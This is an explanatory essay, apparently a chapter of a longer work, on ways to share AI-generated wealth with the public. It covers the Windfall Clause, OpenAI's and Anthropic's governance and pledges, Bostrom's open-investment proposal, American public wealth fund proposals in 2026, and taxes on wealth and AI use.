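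The most detailed plan of this kind is the Windfall Clause, under which a company that signed would have to donate part of its profits if they ever passed set fractions of world output. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *windfall clause*, credits the idea to Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed it at Oxford University in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), and OpenAI was among their funders.

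### How much a company would pay

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration and expect the final numbers to differ.

| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $117 trillion, the brackets change at $117 billion, $1.17 trillion and $11.7 trillion. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe nothing on the first $117 billion and 1% of the rest, or $8.8 billion. With a profit of $5 trillion, it would owe $10.5 billion from the second bracket and $766 billion from the third, for a total of about 15.5% of its profit. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, the smaller payment would be about $1 each and the larger about $95.

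The brackets grow with the world economy. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that earns the same $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion owes only $488 billion.

When "The Windfall Clause" was published, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the second bracket, and the paper found none in history that had reached the third. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The paper included it so that companies would get used to paying, and because a company that has made small payments for years can't easily tell a court that it never meant to be bound.

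However, the brackets depend on the size of each company, not on how concentrated wealth is among people. In the opening case with hundredfold growth, a few thousand owners receive 95% of world output, and the payments would vary enormously depending on how many companies earned that output.

| Companies splitting 95% of world output equally | Total payments, as a share of output | Per person in the world |
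|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | $632,000 |
| 10 | 17% | $244,000 |
| 100 | 0.85% | $12,000 |

The same few thousand people could own all hundred companies. The clause would more than cover the $100,000 floor from the earlier example if there were one company or ten, but would cover about an eighth of the floor if there were a hundred.

### The case under American law

Directors have to act in their company's interest, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, the state where the most major American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts allow gifts to charity under the *business judgment rule*, under which judges mostly defer to directors' decisions. The gift must still be reasonable, and judges take some guidance from US tax law, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income.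 The payment on a $5 trillion profit would exceed that limit.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should look at what the promise was expected to cost when the company made it. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it discounted future costs by 10% a year, the promise's expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare this to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later made him more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, even though that sum would seem an absurd salary in hindsight.

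A shareholder would probably have only three years after the signing to sue. The organisation due to receive the money could enforce the promise as a party to the contract, and American courts tend to uphold promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues say nobody has tested a contract like this. They also looked briefly at Chinese law, which encourages companies to take on social responsibilities, but none of them is an expert in it.

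The argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If a company thought it had a 50% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the same method would put the cost at about $850 billion. Directors would struggle to call that a reasonable gift and would have much less reason to make it. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

### Why a company might sign

A company might sign to please customers, staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those with a poor one. If the same held for star researchers, it would save an AI company a lot of money. Governments might also be less likely to seize a company that had already promised to share. The company would start to benefit when it signed, but might not have to make payments for decades.

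There is a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made a fortune selling uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how big the profits were.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise can be both cheap for companies and valuable for everyone else. A company discounts costs far in the future, but the public has no similar reason to care less about a permanent concentration of wealth just because it begins later. Their argument is fair if the company eventually pays.

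### Ways to avoid paying

A company could try to report its profits through a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the clause to the whole corporate group. They also point out that a company can't lawfully pay dividends out of money it already owes, so it couldn't avoid the obligation by paying its shareholders first. If it sold its AI systems to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

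Reinvestment is a bigger problem. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*). It is forecast to burn $45 billion of cash over the whole year (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). Yet investors who bought shares in November valued it at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). Its owners have become very rich, but a Windfall Clause would have taken nothing from them because the company makes no profit.

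O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to be able to reinvest sensibly, and leave the accounting rules for later. They suggest that payments could depend on a company's market value instead of its profit, or that the company could pay in shares instead of cash. Shares would make it harder to hide the gains, since the recipients would own part of whatever the company had reinvested in. Paying in shares might also help with another objection, that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed. A company could sell new investors a special class of shares with first claim on its profits.

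Even a perfectly drafted contract needs a court that can enforce it, and by then the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, or have better lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the other side's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court, but they don't claim that this would be enough.

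A tax would be harder to avoid, and elected governments would decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept both points and would let a fair global tax replace the clause. They still see a use for the clause because national taxes mainly benefit the nation that collects them.

### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. The first is a fund whose expert managers would pay for whatever improved people's lives most per dollar. The second is a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, and the third would pay teams to use AI for the United Nations' development goals. To prevent corruption, the expert fund could ban its managers from approving grants that mainly helped their own countries. It could also give an outside organisation the right to sue them. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity,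 and attorneys general have little incentive to sue.

All three could leave unelected people in charge of more money than most governments have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the decision-makers or letting beneficiaries challenge them in court. But the clause would leave the company in control of the AI, and they say they avoided the question of who should control it.

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, thinks the company's managers would end up directing the donations. Take a chief executive who owns a tenth of a company with profits of $1 trillion. Without a clause, he receives $100 billion. If a clause takes half the profits, his share falls to $50 billion, but he may direct another $500 billion to his favourite causes. Many tech executives have strong political views and dislike one another's, so each would have more reason to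 race to AGI and to fear a rival getting there first. The clause would also give one person control of money that would otherwise have gone to millions of people through index funds and pensions.

Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company, and suggests options such as equal cash payments to everyone in the world. A commenter objected that O'Keefe and colleagues had already proposed independent recipients so that the chief executive wouldn't control the money. Larks replied that the criticism was about how companies would probably carry out such a promise. Larks also thinks board oversight wouldn't help much, because many technology founders have friendly boards or shares with extra votes.

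The criticism applies strongly to a vague promise to benefit humanity, but much less to a contract with an independent trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a game-theory paper, gives a more optimistic view of the effect on races to develop AI.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of no company that had made a similar promise and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out.

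The trust now exists in a different form, working on ideas and policy with no windfall to pay out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, planned a Windfall Trust that would pay everyone in the world a minimum income, starting with the poorest. In late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. Under an earlier description, Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity. Deric Cheng, who writes for the trust, now describes it as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition. It publishes articles and a newsletter. OpenAI includes a Windfall Trust project on national working groups in a list of policy projects.

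### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

OpenAI's 2018 charter, in a section on broadly distributed benefits, commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that would unduly concentrate power. The charter specifies no amount or recipient, so it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

In 2019 OpenAI made a more concrete promise when it set up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, to raise money. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The limit worked rather like a Windfall Clause built into the shares.

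OpenAI removed the limits when it restructured in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares in a company called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026). It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

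Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and could each receive at most a hundred times their investment, or $1 trillion in total.

| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's share under the limit | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
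| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The crossing point is only approximate, because the real limits varied between investors and the table leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares. Even so, the new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much less if it earns the sort of windfall the limit was meant for.

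OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that the limits had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed far more money than anyone had expected in 2019, and raised $122 billion in March 2026. With a hundredfold limit, those investors could have received $12.2 trillion before the nonprofit got anything from their shares, so keeping the old terms for new investors would have protected little for the nonprofit. A lower limit would have protected more, but might have deterred investors.

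Critics think OpenAI had no right to trade away what the nonprofit gave up. *Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter from a group of former employees and outside experts, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from escaping the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had planned to end that control, but dropped that part of its plan in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. Mowshowitz still called the final deal potentially the largest theft in human history, because he thought the nonprofit's old claim on the profits was worth far more than 26%.

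The Foundation therefore still appoints the company's directors, even though Microsoft owns slightly more of the company (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). This is real legal power, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. If the company broke its promises, those directors would have to act against their own decisions.

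Outsiders have few ways to make AI companies keep these promises. The two attorneys general can act, because they oversee charities and obtained commitments from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over claims that Altman was abandoning its original mission. He lost, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, a video with Grinstein (2026). An ordinary member of the public, without Musk's money or his role in founding the company, has little hope of enforcing the mission.

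### What the OpenAI Foundation spends

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States. Nearly all of this is its stake in OpenAI, and Dobler (2026) stresses in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation* that little of it is available as cash. The stake may be worth more now. At November's price, 26% of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion, but the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI has sold many new shares since the restructuring.

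The Foundation's pledges overlap, so adding them up would count the same money more than once. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, without a firm deadline. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion of that within a year, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in May it set aside $250 million of the $1 billion to help people through the economic transition.

The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and later announced another $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Together these grants equal 0.03% of its assets, and the full $1 billion would equal 0.6%. If the Foundation spent 5% of its assets each year, as private foundations must, it would give away more than $8 billion a year.

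The Foundation can reasonably say that it has only just begun, and that selling shares now could mean giving up much larger donations later. But a grant in 2040 would come too late for someone who loses her job this year. Although the mission is to benefit all of humanity, the 208 organisations were all in the United States.

For the longer run, the Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds among the proposals worth studying.

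### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledge

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a *public benefit corporation*. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. In an article for Fortune (2025), Anthropic described its work with nonprofits as central to its mission as a public benefit corporation. This status lets directors turn down profits for the mission, but it doesn't require them to give away any particular amount.

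Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. Under Delaware law, they need to own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is on a stock exchange. With the company valued at $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake in Anthropic would cost $30 billion, so its recent stock market listing greatly increased the number of people who could sue. A suit would still be hard to win, because directors have a lot of freedom in balancing the different interests.

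Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. In the design it published in 2023, the trustees gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board. This could matter a lot if investors wanted to rush a dangerous system to market. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this provision as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic on LessWrong, argued in 2024 that outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had any real power, since Anthropic hadn't published how large that majority had to be.

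The trust gives its members power over the company but gives the public no income. Separately, Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history (CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026)). At the opening price of $111.50, its seven co-founders were worth a combined $187 billion or so, according to Gândul's *Anthropic a debutat pe Nasdaq cu o evaluare record*, so the 80% they pledged would be about $150 billion. The price fell to around $95 during the day, which cut the value of the pledge by more than $20 billion.

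This pledge is voluntary, so it gives nobody a right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues' point about charities doesn't help much here, because the pledge names no charity that could sue. In the founders' favour, the promise is public and unusually large, and most of their wealth was hard to sell before the listing. They sold more than 23 million shares in the listing (WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)), worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, so people can now start to check whether donations follow.

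The listing also puts the company under more pressure from investors. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI has put off its own listing, which investors expect in 2027.

### Letting the whole world buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI, under government rules and with stronger internal checks, and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy their shares. International agreements could protect foreign shareholders from having their property seized. Other countries would then have a stake in the leading company's success even if it was American.

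He admits that the model is very imperfect. Its main attraction is that it uses existing laws and markets, so it might be ready in time if AGI arrived soon. An international project like CERN would need years of negotiation, and a secret national project would leave the rest of the world with nothing. Investors would also support his model out of self-interest, so it wouldn't depend on anyone's generosity.

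Anthropic's listing is a partial test of the idea. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Those shares were worth at most about $16 billion, or roughly 1% of the company. People with savings could buy some, but in a low-income country a single share, at $83, would have cost at least 7% of the average annual income.

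Governments could buy shares for citizens who can't afford them, but the poorest governments can't afford many either. The entire $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed would buy 0.2% of Anthropic at the offer price. Open investment would still spread ownership among countries and savers much more widely than a closed company would, and shareholders wouldn't have to wait for a founder or a foundation to keep a promise. But it would leave out many of the people whom benefit sharing is supposed to help.

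| Pledge | What it promises | To whom | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (no known signatory) | Up to half of profits in the top bracket | An agreed recipient, for humanity's benefit | The recipient, in court | The company and the recipient together |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI that benefits everyone | All of humanity | Nobody outside OpenAI has a clear right to | OpenAI's leaders |
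| OpenAI's old limit on returns | Everything above the limit | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit, until 2025 | OpenAI has already removed it |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of the company at the restructuring | The Foundation, for its mission | The Foundation and the attorneys general of Delaware and California | The Foundation's board, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Grants for health, AI safety and similar work | Recipients the Foundation chooses | Nobody, until it signs a grant agreement | The Foundation's board |
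| Anthropic's public benefit status | Directors who weigh the public benefit against profit | Humanity in general | Shareholders with $2 million of shares | Shareholders, by vote |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who can choose most of the board | Humanity in general | The trustees | A large majority of shareholders |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth | Causes they choose | Probably nobody | Each founder |
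| Bostrom's open investment (a proposal) | A chance to buy shares | Anyone who can pay | Shareholders, in court | Governments and the companies |

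## Could governments secure a public share of AI wealth?

Governments can tax AI companies, and unlike a pledge, a tax is compulsory. They can also become shareholders and collect dividends. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed versions of both approaches. Several of their plans involve a *public wealth fund*, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public spending.

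### Five American proposals

OpenAI's policy paper came first. It appeared on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper suggests a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory on the paper's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

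Bernie Sanders, a U.S. senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, went much further in June. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make large AI companies hand half their shares to a public fund. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business first. Sanders justifies the levy with a version of the common-knowledge argument, that AI draws its value from everyone's books, code and conversations.

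Sam Altman's offer is at most a tenth as large. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies give a similar stake, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. Sanders told AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) that people who favour 5% may be hoping to "buy off the public".

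President Trump likes the idea of public stakes but hasn't published a plan. In June he said the American public could become a partner in AI companies, but no legal mechanism for this existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The Cato Institute has meanwhile counted 41 companies in which his administration has acquired stakes, as reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The administration agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion, or about $26 per American, for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

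Dario Amodei would share AI wealth mainly through taxes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes a June essay in which he expects rapid growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity. He thinks that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many workers would probably need long-term income support, which taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund. He also mentions universal capital accounts.

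| Proposal | Source of funds | Who owns the shares | Who gets paid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | Partly AI companies | A national fund | Every citizen | An idea for discussion |
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies | A federal fund | People in the United States, directly or through public services | No vote; lapses in January |
| Altman's offer | Donated shares, up to 5% of each company | The government or its fund | American citizens | No agreed terms on record |
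| Trump's statements | Unspecified | The government or the public | "The American public" | No plan for AI developers |
| Amodei's essay | Taxes on companies or capital gains | Private owners, or individuals through capital accounts | Workers who lose income, or everyone | Not a bill |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but Trump vowed to veto their legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sanders would also have to reintroduce his bill, because unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January.

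Sanders has priorities other than his fund. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he will try again in January to pause advanced AI. In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, he also calls for a 5% wealth tax on billionaires, which would pay $3,000 to each member of a working-class family. A small donated stake might have better prospects than his fund because Trump and Altman already like the idea.

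### How much each person would get

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) values the proposed fund at $7 trillion at current share prices. If the fund paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million Americans. Sanders assumes 5%, which comes to just over $1,000 per person a year.

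| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American at 4% | Yearly payment if shared with everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $820 | $34 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $82 | $3.40 |
| 5% of one company worth $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $8 | $0.34 |

The second row is favourable to Altman's idea because it includes chipmakers and data-centre owners that he may not have had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth roughly as much as the company in the third row.

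None of these payments would replace a wage. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. To match that, a fund paying 4% a year would need $300 trillion, about 43 times what Sanders expects. Prospect concludes that replacing lost incomes would soon cost more than an AI boom could provide.

How much AI wealth governments could secure for the public depends on what happens to the wages that employers stop paying when AI replaces workers. If the money becomes profit for AI companies, a public fund that owns half of those companies has a claim on half of the profit. If competition forces AI companies to pass the savings on to their customers, the fund gets much less, but people can buy more with each dollar.

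### Where the cash would come from

Sanders's fund couldn't sell its shares, so its cash would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, which is 5% of $7 trillion. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms don't make a profit. OpenAI couldn't pay a dividend without raising more money.

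The bill also doesn't give anyone a legal right to $1,000. It lets Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Later laws would decide how to split the money, so a new Congress could end the payments and build hospitals instead.

Sanders says that because the public would pay nothing for the shares, it can't lose money even if the AI boom ends. But a 60% fall in share prices would cut the payout from about $1,030 per person to about $410, which would hurt anyone who relied on it.

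The fund would at least tend to pay most when people needed it most, because AI shares would probably be worth a lot if AI had replaced many workers and less if most people still had jobs. The bill also brings in new companies as they pass $200 million in AI sales, so the fund would get half of an unknown robotics company that overtook today's leaders. This answers Patel's worry about choosing which shares to hand out.

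### What oil funds can teach

Norway created its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and supports a generous welfare state. Sanders's $7 trillion would be about $21,000 per American, so Norway's fund is about 19 times as large per person.

Alaska pays its residents a yearly cheque from its Permanent Fund. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The cheque was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 cheque was less than 1% of the fund's value per resident. State politicians decide the amount each year, and a bigger cheque leaves less money for schools and roads. Payments from a national fund could be just as erratic if they depended on yearly votes in Congress.

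The comparison with oil fails in three ways. Norway's oil belonged to the state before anyone drilled for it, but OpenAI's shares already belong to people who bought or earned them. An oil company that leaves Norway has to leave the oil behind, whereas an AI company can take its models and much of its staff. Oil also exists whether or not anyone invests, while new AI models will exist only if someone pays to build them, so a heavy levy can shrink the wealth it is meant to share.

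The funds also differ in risk. Norway turns income from one volatile commodity into shares in thousands of companies around the world. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies and never sell them. OpenAI's version is closer to Norway's because it could buy a broad range of assets, but it would need money to buy them. Economists have warned that because the US government runs a deficit, it would have to borrow to build up a fund, though it could avoid this if companies donated shares or the government collected them through a levy.

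### Who would control the companies?

Sanders wants the fund to have votes as well as dividends. Each company would have to issue the fund new shares of every class in proportion, so founders couldn't keep control through special shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and it would need few votes from other shareholders to pass one. Its representatives on company boards could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and the bill would protect them from being sued for it.

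A seven-member commission would cast the votes. The leaders of the Senate and the House would submit lists of candidates, the president would appoint members from those lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party, none could own AI shares, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. These are useful protections, but if one party held Congress and the White House, its leaders would write the lists and choose the members.

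The commission's instructions could also conflict. It must promote worker welfare, but it must not use its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each planned a product that would eliminate a million jobs. Blocking only one would mostly help the other company, while blocking both might break the rule against coordination.

Recent events give reason to worry about political control. Trump announced the Intel stake days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign. In November the White House helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia. Trump, who owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

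The government owned no stake in Nvidia at the time, however, so a president can pressure a company without one. Non-voting shares would pay the same dividends as voting shares without making such pressure easier. But giving the public more say over AI is a large part of Sanders's aim, and non-voting shares would not do that.

### Regulating a company you profit from

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in AI companies to a referee with a stake in the teams. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. An article in Prospect suggests that Altman may see a 5% stake as a cheap way to avoid strict regulation or to encourage a ban on Chinese competitors.

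Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts. Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and a president could help it with government contracts or trade rules.

The federal government already has this conflict of interest, because its 21% corporate tax gives it 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on about 4 cents of the remaining 79, and a 50% stake would add about 40 cents. By this measure, Altman's offer would change the government's incentives slightly, and Sanders's levy would nearly triple its interest in AI profits.

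Voters' incentives might change more. When Nvidia pays its taxes, voters don't receive a payment directly from the company. But if everyone received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a safety rule that halved the payment would be hard to pass.

### Would investors still pay for AI?

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after Sanders's levy, with half its shares in the fund and half held by private owners. It wants to raise $10 billion by selling new shares. The bill would require it to give the fund an equal number of new shares for free, to keep the fund's stake at 50%.

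If the new money adds $10 billion to the company's value, the company is worth $110 billion. The fund's half is worth $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the old private shareholders are left with $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than they had before raising the money. They break even only if the investment adds $20 billion to the company's value, so they would reject many projects that are worth more than they cost.

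This rule doesn't apply to borrowed money or reinvested profits, so a profitable chipmaker could cope with it much better than a developer that loses money and funds itself by selling shares.

The levy would also discourage people from starting companies. In an earlier example, investors in a start-up had a 1 in 50 chance of getting back 100 times their money, which doubled it on average. If the start-up has to give away half its shares when it succeeds, they get back only 50 times their money, and on average they break even. Every successful newcomer would face the levy, although Sanders calls it "one-time".

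He might accept slower investment, because he says Americans must be able to slow AI down. But slower growth would mean smaller dividends, so his fund can't fully serve both aims. A single donation of 5% would affect investment much less but also raise much less money.

Some people who lost shares wouldn't be rich. Public pension funds such as California's CalPERS own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with large AI businesses, and the levy would halve the value of those holdings. The funds' members would also get the yearly payment, but some would lose more than they gained.

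A government can avoid this by buying shares at the market price. Canada has a small stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, through its state-owned development bank. This takes nothing from other owners, but taxpayers bear the losses if the company fails.

### Taxing AI wealth without owning it

How much a tax raises depends on what it applies to. Suppose the founder with $50 trillion earns 10% a year, or $5 trillion. He sells $1 billion of shares to cover his living expenses and reinvests everything else.

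| Tax | What the founder pays |
|---|---|
| 2% a year on wealth | $1 trillion a year |
| 25% on capital gains when he sells shares | At most $250 million a year |
| 50% on what he spends | At most $500 million a year |
| 90% on inheritance | Nothing until he dies, then $45 trillion if the fortune hasn't grown |

A capital gains tax, which Amodei suggests, misses nearly all of this fortune unless it also applies to gains on shares the founder keeps. A wealth tax covers those shares every year, but it requires someone to value companies that don't trade on a stock exchange, and it reduces the reward for saving.

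Under the consumption tax that Tom Holden favours, the founder would pay nothing on the trillions he invests in machines that make goods for other people, and would be taxed only when he spends money on himself. This is a good answer to concerns about unequal living standards, but it does nothing about the power that comes from owning $50 trillion.

An inheritance tax takes nothing from a founder while he builds the company, but the revenue comes in large, irregular amounts and, if Mowshowitz is right about medicine, might never come.

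Land and natural resources are the easiest things to tax, because owners can't move land abroad and a tax doesn't reduce the amount of it. But income from land and natural resources is only 5% of world income. Even if governments took all of it, they would raise only about $710 a year for each person on Earth. The tax would raise far more if that share grew as Trammell and Patel think it might.

*Token taxes* apply to the use of AI. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of one. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on purchases of AI services. If a million tokens cost $10, a 10% tax would raise up to $1. The main attraction is that a country can collect the tax where people use AI, even if the developer and its machines are abroad. Kenya could tax Kenyan customers of an American model much as it taxes other sales.

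The tax rate needs to be set carefully because AI prices fall quickly. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens raises a $10 price by 10% and a $1 price by 100%. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but its revenue falls with the price unless people use much more AI. Both taxes also raise costs for hospitals and schools, and miss people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Because both are taxes on using AI, a company's customers may pay most of the tax while its shareholders keep their gains.

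### When wealth can move

In November, California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026.

Some billionaires had already left California. Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026) reports that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, left because of the proposed tax. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that, because of departures, the tax would miss $540 billion, or 30% of Californian billionaires' wealth. The study estimated that the tax might raise $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters promised.

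That was still a lot of money. The state's nonpartisan analyst expected the measure to raise tens of billions of dollars and possibly reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year on an ongoing basis, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). At that rate, the lost income tax would take more than 30 years to cancel out even the Stanford figure. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the measure.

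The campaign also showed how the wealthy can spend money to protect their fortunes from taxes. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, and Brin alone gave $102 million. A 5% tax on his estimated $231 billion would have cost him about $11.6 billion, more than a hundred times his donation. Voters also passed Proposition 42, which limits new taxes on personal assets, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*.

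A national tax is harder to escape than a state one. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and can charge wealthy people who give up their citizenship. But it can't stop investors from building their next data centre in another country. Suppose a data centre earns 10% a year before tax in any country. If country A takes 30% of that and country B takes 10%, an investor would keep 7% in A and 9% in B, and so builds in B. A can attract the next data centre by cutting its tax to 5%, but B can then cut its own tax further. Both may end up collecting almost nothing, even though both would have been better off if each had charged 30%.

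Today many businesses stay in high-tax countries because they need the workers there. Full automation would remove that reason, so Trammell and Patel think a tax on capital would have to be global. They also want it to tax larger fortunes at higher rates. In the earlier example of two families whose wealth grew by 5% and 8% a year, the gap would keep growing if the tax lowered both growth rates by one percentage point, but would stop growing if it lowered the faster rate by three points more than the slower one.

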